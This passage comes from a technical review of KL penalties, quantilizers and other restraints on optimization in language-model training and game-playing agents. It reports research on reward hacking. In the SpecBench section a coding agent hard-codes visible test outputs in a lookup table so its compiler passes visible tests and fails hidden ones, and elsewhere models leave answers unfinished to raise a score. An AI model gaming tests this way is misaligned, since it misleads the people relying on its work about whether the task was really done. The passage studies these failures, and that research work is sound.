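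The evidence that growth is slow is therefore strong, but the evidence that it follows a square root is weaker. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. The experiment also stopped at 8,192 draws, or about 8 nats, and trained no policies by reinforcement learning.

Gold scores for four of the test prompts were not quite normally distributed, but in each case the longer tail was on the low-scoring side. The scores showed no sign of the heavy upper tails that make an agent lose so much performance when its choices are capped.

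Designers can raise the limit by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues apply their reinforcement learning curve to a case where designers split a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and retrain the proxy before each one. Each round gains (*d*/*k*) × (*A* − *B* ln(*d*/*k*)), so the *k* rounds together gain *Bd* ln *k* more than a single round over the whole distance. The calculation assumes that *A* and *B* stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, but they did not test either assumption.

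### Training directly on preferences

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. The formula for a KL-regularized agent's optimal policy implies that each answer's score equals β × ln(*p*/*b*) plus a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relationship to train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising β × ln(*p*/*b*) for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A large β still keeps the policy near its base.

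Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as in the experiments with reward models. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a parabola in *d* fitted about as well.

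Models with loose KL limits did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and got worse from then on. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the base policy and declined less, and the largest of them showed little or no decline.

The decline occurs even without a separate reward model because the comparisons leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, where one person prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. DPO then requires only that the policy change the probabilities of these two answers by the same factor relative to the base policy. A policy can meet this requirement equally well by splitting its choices between the two or by almost always giving the third answer, which nobody has judged.

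Small KL budgets also had a drawback, because models with them relied more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length. This tendency was strongest in the smallest model.

### Softer selection among drafts

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studied a softer version of best-of-*n*, in which the agent draws *n* answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The agent picks at random when λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-*n* as λ grows.

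The first experiment used an artificial proxy reward for 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The proxy matched the true reward except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. Ordinary best-of-*n* picks an answer from this 5% about half the time with 14 draws and 92% of the time with 50. From about 50 draws onwards, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*.

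With proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, soft selection reached the peak gold reward and avoided the later decline. Ordinary best-of-*n* did the same when the researchers chose the right number of draws, so most of the benefit came from choosing the strength of selection well. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best selection strength λ was zero, which is plain imitation.

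Finding the best setting requires some answers with known true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating the method once with a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run all the time. They also prove that, for best-of-*n*, the average true reward has at most one turning point as *n* increases, which makes the search easier.

### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty normally measures divergence from the same base policy throughout training. Some developers periodically replace that reference with the current policy. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. With a penalty coefficient of β, one round of optimization multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), so *i* rounds multiply it by one proportional to exp(*i* × score/β). A single round with a coefficient of β/*i* would produce the same policy.

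In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that resets did more than this in practice. They trained four models to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. The table gives the win rates.

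| Model | Imitation only | DPO | Reinforcement learning, fixed KL penalty | Reinforcement learning, KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the models and lowered it by half a point for the fourth. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed values of β tested matched the result with resets. DPO trailed reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty by half a point to 16 points.

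Ackermann and colleagues think that resets help because long training after each one moves the model to a region where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the score. The proxy agreed better with the gold model in such regions. They then tried to reach these regions directly with gradient regularization, which penalizes the model when small parameter changes would sharply alter the score, but doesn't tie it to its base policy.

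The next table gives win rates for general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. It also supplied the preferences for training the proxy.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

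Here, the KL penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points compared with no penalty. Early stopping alone can't explain the improvement, because the researchers stopped every run early. The penalty also raised the win rate in Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot environment, but by less. The result here seems to conflict with Gao's, possibly because this training method had no equivalent of PPO's limit on each update, so the explicit penalty had a larger effect.

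Resets made little difference for the two smaller models and lowered the largest one's win rate by 3.6 points. Gradient regularization, which allowed the policy to move freely, did best at every size, beating the KL penalty by 1.6 to 6.4 points. For these models, the KL penalty was still better than no restraint.

### When caution lowers the gold reward

A KL penalty can also be far too strong. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. During training, a proxy compared pairs of each model's own stories, and DPO updated the model on the results. The 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit.

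Weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a 765-point lead means winning about 99% of pairwise comparisons. The weakest penalty gave the best result, so the ideal setting may be weaker still.

Training for too long did much less harm. In 16 other runs, all with β = 0.02, the gold rating ended an average of 60 to 130 points below its peak, depending on the type of proxy. A model at its peak would therefore beat its final version about 59 to 68% of the time. These runs lasted only about 460 steps, and the rating might have fallen further in longer ones.

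A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how hard designers can optimize against it. Raychev and colleagues found that training against a proxy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version with 82.3%. For models trained with DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between how accurately a model ranked answers and the quality of the answers it wrote.

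Some designs lower the true reward because they are cautious in the wrong way. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared several designs on one small language model. The table shows each design's highest gold reward, averaged over five runs and measured as an improvement over the base policy.

| Design | Peak gold reward |
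|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with no KL penalty | 1.27 |
| PPO with no KL penalty | 1.20 |
| Averaging several reward models | 0.94 |
| Discouraging answers unlike the training data | 0.96 |
| Maximizing the worst plausible reward | 0.79 |
| Minimizing the worst plausible regret | 1.43 |

The last two designs use a range of reward functions close to the proxy. The first maximizes the lowest reward the policy could get across that range. The second minimizes the largest regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. The gold reward was 38% lower than GRPO's with the first design and 13% higher with the second.

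For example, suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and errors in these scores total at most 2 points. In the worst case for the first design, the whole error falls on its most likely answer, so it gives the top two answers a probability of 50% each. In general, this design chooses equally among some number of top-scoring answers, so it is a quantilizer whose base policy makes every possible answer equally likely. The regret-based design instead chooses the best answer 75% of the time and the second-best 25%. If the scores are right, the regret-based design averages a reward of 2.75, compared with 2.5 for the first design.

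Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-based design never gets less true reward than the worst-case design if the proxy ranks the answers correctly. The trained versions only approximate these ideal policies. The comparison also favours the unpenalized methods, because it uses each run's peak gold reward, which a developer without a gold model couldn't identify.

### Gold models and human judgement

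The gold model is a stand-in for people, and its ratings may differ from another judge's. Raychev and colleagues compared proxies that gave an immediate verdict on two stories with proxies that reasoned first. The gold model rated the policies trained with immediate verdicts higher in seven of eight settings. In two of these, its ratings implied that those policies would win about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons. A different model, with 235 billion parameters, compared 40 pairs of stories from each of the two settings and preferred those policies' stories only 43% and 63% of the time.

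The gold model itself gave immediate verdicts, so it may have shared some preferences with the proxies it favoured. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy opened with the same line. A judge that sees only one story from each policy at a time cannot detect this repetition, but someone who asks for several stories would soon notice it.

Gao and colleagues point out that their method does not measure any gap between the labels and what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would reward the same behavior.

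When the proxy and the gold model share an error, exploiting it raises both scores. Reward hacking is then counted as a real improvement, and the experiments overstate how much performance a mild optimizer loses. The harder optimizer would also win customers this way only if customers overlook the same flaws as the judges.

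## Language models trained on checkable answers, with and without a KL penalty

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a language model's answers, so developers don't need a learned model of human judgement. The program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and gives 1 point for success and 0 for failure.

A KL penalty looks harder to justify when a program checks the final answers, because the program makes far fewer errors than a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues found that, with learned preference scores, the penalty worked mainly as a way of stopping early. If the program's score is nearly the true goal, stopping early lowers performance.

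The few controlled comparisons partly support this view. Removing the penalty made little difference in one set of short runs and helped in a later stage of training, but models trained without it can get worse if training goes on too long.

### How the training works

GRPO samples several answers to each problem and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores for that problem don't change the model.

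Most versions also limit each update, as PPO does. Once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%, since the model wrote the answers, training stops pushing it further in that direction. Many small updates can still take the model far from its reference model, but this limit restrains optimization somewhat even without a KL penalty.

### What the penalty should cost in theory

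Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the ideal KL-regularized agent for scores of 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. If the base policy is right with probability *a*, the agent's accuracy is

*a* × e^(1/β) / (1 − *a* + *a* × e^(1/β))

The table applies his formulas to problems of different difficulty.

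| Base policy's accuracy | β that gives 90% accuracy | KL divergence at 90% accuracy (nats) | KL divergence at 100% accuracy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 5.89 | 6.91 |

An agent can reach perfect accuracy with a divergence of only −ln *a* nats by giving just the correct answers, in the same proportions as the base policy gives them. Dymetman calls this policy the filtered model, and the ideal agent approaches it as β shrinks. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the ideal agent would almost never be wrong, even on a problem that the base policy solves once in a billion attempts.

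A quantilizer does as well as a maximizer if *q* is no larger than the base policy's accuracy *a*, because its whole top fraction then consists of correct answers and no answer can score more than 1. On harder problems, its accuracy is *a*/*q*. If the base policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would solve it only 10% of the time.

According to this theory, a penalty of 0.001 should cause essentially no loss in performance. But the theory describes the best possible policy, which real training may not find.

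### Comparisons with and without the penalty

The table below combines results from *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The last two papers plot their results without listing the scores, so the table describes those results in words. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

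| Model | What the score rewards | β | Benchmark | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness | 0.001 | Average of five mathematics tests | 53.37% | 53.97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness and brevity | 0.001 | Same | 52.64% | 52.82% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness and relevance | 0.001 | Same | 54.13% | 53.31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, second stage of training | Correctness | 0.001 | AIME 2024 | Little further improvement | Better |
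| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after its peak | Correctness | 0.001 to 0.1 | AIME 2024 | Decline after a delay | Immediate decline |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after its peak | Correctness | 1.0 | AIME 2024 | Stable, but no improvement | Immediate decline |

Han and colleagues trained each version of the smallest model for 500 steps. Before training, the model averaged 41.48%. When the score rewarded only correctness, training raised the average by 12.5 points without the KL penalty and by 11.9 points with it, so the penalty reduced the improvement by about 5%. Averaged over the three kinds of score, the results with and without the penalty differ by 0.01 points.

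The individual differences are too small to interpret with confidence. Even with 13,736 questions across the five tests, chance could easily produce a half-point gap between two equally good models.

In the third row, the score included a bonus for answers that are much more predictable when the model can see the question than when it can't. Han and colleagues introduced this bonus to favour short, relevant answers. Removing the KL penalty shortened the answers and lowered accuracy, perhaps because training then optimized the bonus more strongly. This would fit the idea that a KL penalty is more useful when the score contains a proxy. The second row is evidence against it, because that score also contains a proxy, a bonus for brevity, and removing the penalty slightly raised accuracy.

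He et al. found a clearer disadvantage to the KL penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, allowing longer answers at each successive stage. After a first stage with β = 0.001, they continued from the same checkpoint twice, once with the same penalty and once without it. The penalty quickly pulled the model back towards the original (reference) model, and the trained model's AIME score improved little after that. They therefore trained all their released models without a penalty.

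This comparison covers only one value of β, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The reference model was also out of date by the second stage. Resetting it to the improved model might have avoided the problem, but He and colleagues did not report testing this.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, saw a similar trade-off when they varied β on a set of mathematics problems. A stronger penalty gave more training reward per nat of divergence, but kept the model so close to its reference that it improved less overall.

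### How such a small penalty can hold a model back

The length of the answers may explain the result of He and colleagues, which is surprising in light of Dymetman's formula. The penalty applies to every token, and the original model's answers to AIME problems averaged more than 10,000 tokens. If a trained model differs from its reference by 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over 10,000 tokens is 500 nats. Multiplying that by the penalty coefficient of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer.

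The ideal agent avoids this problem because it changes the probabilities of complete answers just enough to exclude the wrong ones, which takes only a few nats of KL divergence for the whole answer. Real training adjusts billions of parameters shared by all answers, so it may also change wording, length and layout in ways that add divergence without improving accuracy.

If this explanation is right, the same β restrains a model more when its answers are longer. That could be why a β of 0.001 made little difference to Han and colleagues' model, whose answers averaged under 800 tokens. The two experiments also differed in model, training data and number of steps, so comparing them cannot show whether answer length was the reason.

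### Whether longer runs reverse the comparison

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's score on AIME 2024 peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps and then fell, although its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Checking answers correctly did not prevent this, because the model was learning habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones.

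They then restarted training from the best checkpoint with various KL penalties, using that checkpoint as the reference. Penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A penalty of 1.0 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. When they used the original model as the reference instead, performance fell quickly.

None of these penalties offered a lasting advantage over stopping training at the best checkpoint, but a penalty that delays the decline would help a developer who can't identify that checkpoint. Identifying it is easier with checkable answers than with preference scores, because the developer can test each checkpoint on new problems with known answers.

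Training without a KL penalty does not always fail so early. He et al. trained a baseline for 2,700 steps with neither a KL penalty nor a bonus for varied answers, and it improved steadily, reaching 69.2% on AIME 2024.

The number of updates made from each batch of answers may explain part of the difference. The baseline of He and colleagues used each batch for one update, while Huang and colleagues made 16 smaller updates per batch. When He and colleagues tried two or four updates per batch, their model's answers quickly became less varied and its test scores stopped improving consistently. Some of the apparent harm from removing the KL penalty may therefore come from reusing old answers. The two runs were similar in length when counted in updates, though, since Huang and colleagues' 140 steps of 16 updates make 2,240. Neither experiment shows how a model would do after ten times as much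 training.

### A different way to stay near the reference

Huang and colleagues also designed ARMOR, a method that replaces the penalty with examples from the reference model. For each problem, 15 answers come from the current model and one correct answer comes from the reference, so training continues to include solutions that already worked.

They also changed the limit on each update so that it applies to a mixture of the two models, with a weight α on the current one. For an answer the program wants to encourage, the highest probability that a token can reach in one round of updates becomes

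(1 + ε) × current probability + ε × (1 − α)/α × reference probability

where ε is the usual limit. With their settings of ε = 0.28 and α = 0.9375, consider a token that the reference model would choose half the time but the current model would choose only 1% of the time. The usual limit would let its probability rise to 1.28%, while the new one allows 2.21%. The model can return more quickly to things the reference did often, if they lead to correct answers.

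The next table gives the average score on three sets of competition problems. The scores may be slightly too high because each comes from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2024, one of the three sets.

| Model and training method | Best checkpoint without ARMOR | After further training with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% |
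| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% |

The method requires about 25% more computation to generate answers. Adding the reference answers without changing the update limit kept training stable but gave a smaller improvement. Changing the limit without adding the answers gave a higher peak, followed by a decline.

These results suggest that tying a model to a trusted one can improve performance on checkable tasks, even where a KL penalty does not. But part of ARMOR's advantage comes from allowing larger updates, so it is not simply a more cautious design. The best versions also occasionally replaced the reference model with the current one, which undermines any safety guarantee based on staying close to the original model.

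### Diversity of answers and retained skills

One reason to keep a model near its reference is to preserve the variety of its answers. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 65% of problems and never solves the rest. The second does better with one attempt, but with four independent attempts, the first solves 97% of problems and the second still solves 65%. Variety helps when a customer can test several answers and keep one that works, as is often possible with code.

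Dymetman reports growing evidence that training on checkable answers makes a model's first attempt more accurate but reduces the share of problems it can solve in many attempts, sometimes below the original model's. The score does not penalize this loss, because a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as many points as one that can produce a hundred different ones.

In theory, even a very small KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of variety, because the filtered model is the perfectly accurate policy closest to the base policy. Dymetman argues that this benefit can disappear in practice if the trained model cannot represent the filtered model. A small penalty then leaves so much weight on accuracy that training favours a few memorized answers over a varied set with occasional errors.

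He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The base policy gets about 35% right. The trained policy's last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first symbol, but it can still be correct by repeating one symbol three times. With β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of its output, and with β = 0.1, 000 alone did. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six correct sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two.

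The example is tiny, and Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a proof about large models. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their 7-billion-parameter model. The usual KL divergence is high when a model gives answers that its reference would rarely give, but it can stay low when the model stops giving answers that the reference often gives. If the reference uses ten methods equally often and the trained model uses only one of them, the divergence is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. With the two models swapped in the formula, it is infinite. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, increasing β sharply reduced the usual divergence but had much less effect on the swapped one.

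Developers can also encourage variety directly, as He and colleagues did with a bonus for less predictable output. The bonus switched on only when the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is, fell below a target. They adjusted the bonus automatically because fixed settings were unreliable. With a fixed coefficient of 0.0001, variety still collapsed, while coefficients of 0.0005 and above eventually made the output so random that the model stopped working. Like the bonus that Çağatan and Zhao tested, this is a form of regularization, but it does not favour the original model's behaviour.

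A KL penalty might also help a model keep skills that the training does not test. Han and colleagues give this as a reason for using one, but they compared models with and without it only on mathematics. Huang and colleagues also tested science questions and general knowledge. Further training with ARMOR raised these scores by 2 to 6 points after DAPO and lowered them by 1 to 2 points after QAE. They did not report these scores for models trained with an ordinary KL penalty, so none of the comparisons above measures how much the penalty protects other skills.

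### What developers do

Published training recipes differ on whether to use the KL penalty. DAPO (Yu et al., 2025) omits it. According to Dymetman, the argument for omitting it is that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. A model that learns to work through a problem over thousands of tokens may need to behave very differently from its starting point. He et al. dropped the penalty based on their own comparison, and Huang et al. dropped it because none of the penalty strengths they tried allowed stable improvement.

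Other developers kept a weak penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that helped popularize this kind of training, was trained with β = 0.001 and a periodically updated reference model. Tang and colleagues at Meta chose the same β for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They found that it helped keep the models from losing the required answer format and from drifting too far when updates were noisy. Han and colleagues also used 0.001 in their main experiments.

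Whether to use a KL penalty may depend partly on how reliable the reward is. Tang and colleagues designed their method for problems such as proofs, where no simple program can check the answer. They rewarded the model according to how probable a known solution became after its reasoning. This reward is noisier than a check of the final number, so there are more errors for a penalty to protect against.

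These recipes are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons because they differ in model, data, answer length and update rules at once. A model that succeeded without a KL penalty might have done even better with one. The recipes show that developers consider the penalty optional. Some remove it when it seems to slow progress, and those who keep it make it so small that it would hardly change the ideal agent's behavior.

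### Checkable scores can also be gamed

A program can check answers perfectly and still fail to measure much of what the user wants. He et al. encountered this problem when they excluded unfinished answers when calculating advantages, so that their model would not be penalized for exceeding the length limit. Accuracy among finished answers rose, but the model left more and more answers unfinished, so its overall accuracy fell. They considered this a form of reward hacking.

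The gap between score and goal can be much larger in programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, from writing a program that reads a common data format to writing a complete operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would check both at once.

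The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods the researchers tried. The gap could be larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

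In the most extreme case, the agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler only looked up outputs in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded it because the lookup table scored higher. A satisficer that accepted the first program to pass half of the visible tests would have avoided the lookup table. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and a compiler that fails most of the hidden tests would still be little use to a customer.

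Such deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code that each passed their own tests but did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, but some of it may reflect how hard the tasks are. More capable models had smaller gaps, which supports this interpretation.

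Adding visible tests that combined several features narrowed the gap in some cases. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler task. More searching did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often became worse.

Zhao and colleagues did not train any models, so their results do not show whether a KL penalty would reduce the problem. They cite another 2026 benchmark, by Thaman, in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

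Dymetman's formula suggests that a penalty would help when the base policy writes genuine programs much more often than tricks that pass the same tests. The ideal KL-regularized agent multiplies the probability of every program that passes the visible tests by the same factor, so genuine programs and tricks keep the same relative odds as under the base policy. Suppose the base policy writes a genuine program that passes every visible test once in 100 attempts and a lookup table once in 10,000. With a small β, the agent would pass the tests almost every time and use the lookup table about 1% of the time. A maximizer gets the same score from either, so nothing in its objective would stop it from always using the table.

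On a harder task, where the base policy writes a genuine program only once in a million attempts, the same agent would use the lookup table 99% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would use it only 1% of the time but would fail the visible tests in about 99% of its attempts.

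## Contests between agents in games, sales and negotiations

In several games, agents that stay near human play have won more often than less restrained ones, mainly where success depends on predicting people or getting their help. A slight weakness in a mild design can still lose many contests, because opponents respond to what an agent does, whereas a coding test is fixed.

### Search that stays close to human play

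Models that imitate human moves usually play worse than the people they learned from. One version of the chess model Maia learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess, but it plays below their level except in very fast games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to make such models stronger without making them less human-like.

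They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game one line at a time. At each position along a line, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *b* × √*N* / (*n* + 1)

Here *Q* is the current estimate of the result after the move, and *b* is the move's probability under the human model, which serves as the base policy. The search has tried this move *n* times and has tried moves from this position a total of *N* times. The designer chooses the constant *c*. When a line reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the likely result, and the program updates *Q* for every move on the line.

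The second term is larger for moves that people often play, but it shrinks each time the search tries the move. After the search, the agent picks each move with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that this agent is approximately KL-regularized. The search repeatedly tries the move with the highest total, so *Q* + (*c*/√*N*) × *b*/*p* becomes roughly equal for all moves, where *p* is a move's share of the tries. An agent that maximizes its average *Q* minus a KL penalty of strength *c*/√*N* satisfies the same condition. The penalty uses the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, but Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical.

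For example, suppose people play three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the moves are worth 0, 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 50 tries with *c* = 2, the agent would pick the third move about half the time. With *c* = 10, it would pick that move only 14% of the time.

The table shows how often the agents' top-ranked move matched the move a person played. The chess results are for the Maia model described above, and the Go model learned from professional games.

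| Setting | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| *c* = 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| *c* = 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| *c* = 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| *c* = 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| *c* = 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Jacob and colleagues also ran 1,000 games between the search agent and the imitation model at each setting. At most settings, the search agent was both stronger than the imitation model and better at predicting human moves. At some of these, it won more than 90% of games. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, so a little planning makes the model more like them.

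These win rates measure the gain over imitation, not the loss compared with an unrestricted engine, because the opponent was the imitation model. A 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, which would still leave an agent based on this version of Maia well short of a world champion. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, plays better than any person. A match against such an engine would show how many wins an agent gives up because of the restraint in chess or Go.

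### A light penalty in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues compared restrained and unrestrained search in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their moves at the same time. They used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk but a unit can still support another player's move.

Their agent, piKL-HedgeBot, plans each turn in four steps:

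- A model of human play proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
- A network trained on human games estimates how good each combination of actions would be for each player.
- The program simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player favours actions that have done well so far, with a KL penalty of strength λ for departing from the human model.
- The agent averages its own policies from all the rounds and picks an action from the result.

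Over more rounds, each player's policy approaches the usual formula for a KL-regularized agent, with λ in place of β. Unlike in a solo task, each action's score depends on what the other six players do.

At each setting of λ, the agent played 700 games against six copies of the imitation model. With λ = 0.1, it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation model and predicted human moves equally well. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better.

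The advantage over unpenalized search was less certain against a wider range of opponents. When the researchers drew all seven players at random from eight agents, piKL-HedgeBot with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% of the points, and a similar agent without the penalty averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance could explain the gap. The imitation model averaged 7.9%.

The unpenalized agent also chose from only the 30 actions that the human model proposed, so it was not a full optimizer either. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has roughly 140 trillion possible actions. The light penalty did no measurable harm to an agent that was already close to human play, but the experiment did not test a search over all the actions.

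### A tournament against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this method to train an agent called Diplodocus. To allow for people who differ in how closely they follow common habits, Diplodocus draws a penalty for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in each round of planning. It then chooses its own action with a penalty of only 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a stronger penalty makes its openings more varied and human-like.

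Diplodocus learned by playing against itself, with the KL penalty applied throughout. Its estimates of a position's value were therefore based on the players continuing in a fairly human way. The "Low" version trained with penalties of 0.0001 and 0.1, and the "High" version with 0.01 and 0.1.

Bakhtin and colleagues held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. The researchers also tested the agents against other AI agents. The table gives average scores. Seven equal players would each get about 14%.

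| Agent | Use of human data | Score against people | Score against AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty throughout training | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty, sometimes weaker | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitators of people, with no penalty on itself | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DNVI | Started from imitation, then trained without a penalty | Did not play | 15% ± 1 |
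| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

Among the 43 players with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating. BRBot came sixth and DORA 32nd.

Each agent played only 50 games against people, so the margins of error are wide. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

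The games between AI agents allow a more precise comparison. DNVI and Diplodocus used the same network architecture and a similar training procedure, but Diplodocus scored almost twice as much. In a further test, agents trained by different methods used the same search procedure, and each played six copies of a human-like opponent. Those trained without a penalty still did far worse. These results come close to a direct comparison between a restrained agent and an unrestrained version of itself, and the restrained agent did better.

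BRBot's result illustrates reward hacking in a contest. BRBot was a maximizer trained against a model of human play that made mistakes real people rarely make. Bakhtin and colleagues think Diplodocus did better partly because it did not rely on such mistakes.

Diplodocus is nevertheless weak evidence for the kind of restraint that safety might require, because its penalty during play was tiny. Always taking an action with base probability *b* incurs a penalty of λ × ln(1/*b*). A KL-regularized agent chooses the policy that scores best after the penalty, so on one turn it can lose at most that much compared with always taking the action. If winning the whole game is worth 1 point and people take the action once in a million times, the loss is at most 0.0014 points with λ = 0.0001. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 1.4 points, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the game is worth.

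Diplodocus was therefore almost a maximizer over the actions it considered. Much of its advantage probably came from realistic expectations about other players, which it learned by staying near human play during training.

### Cooperation and pure competition

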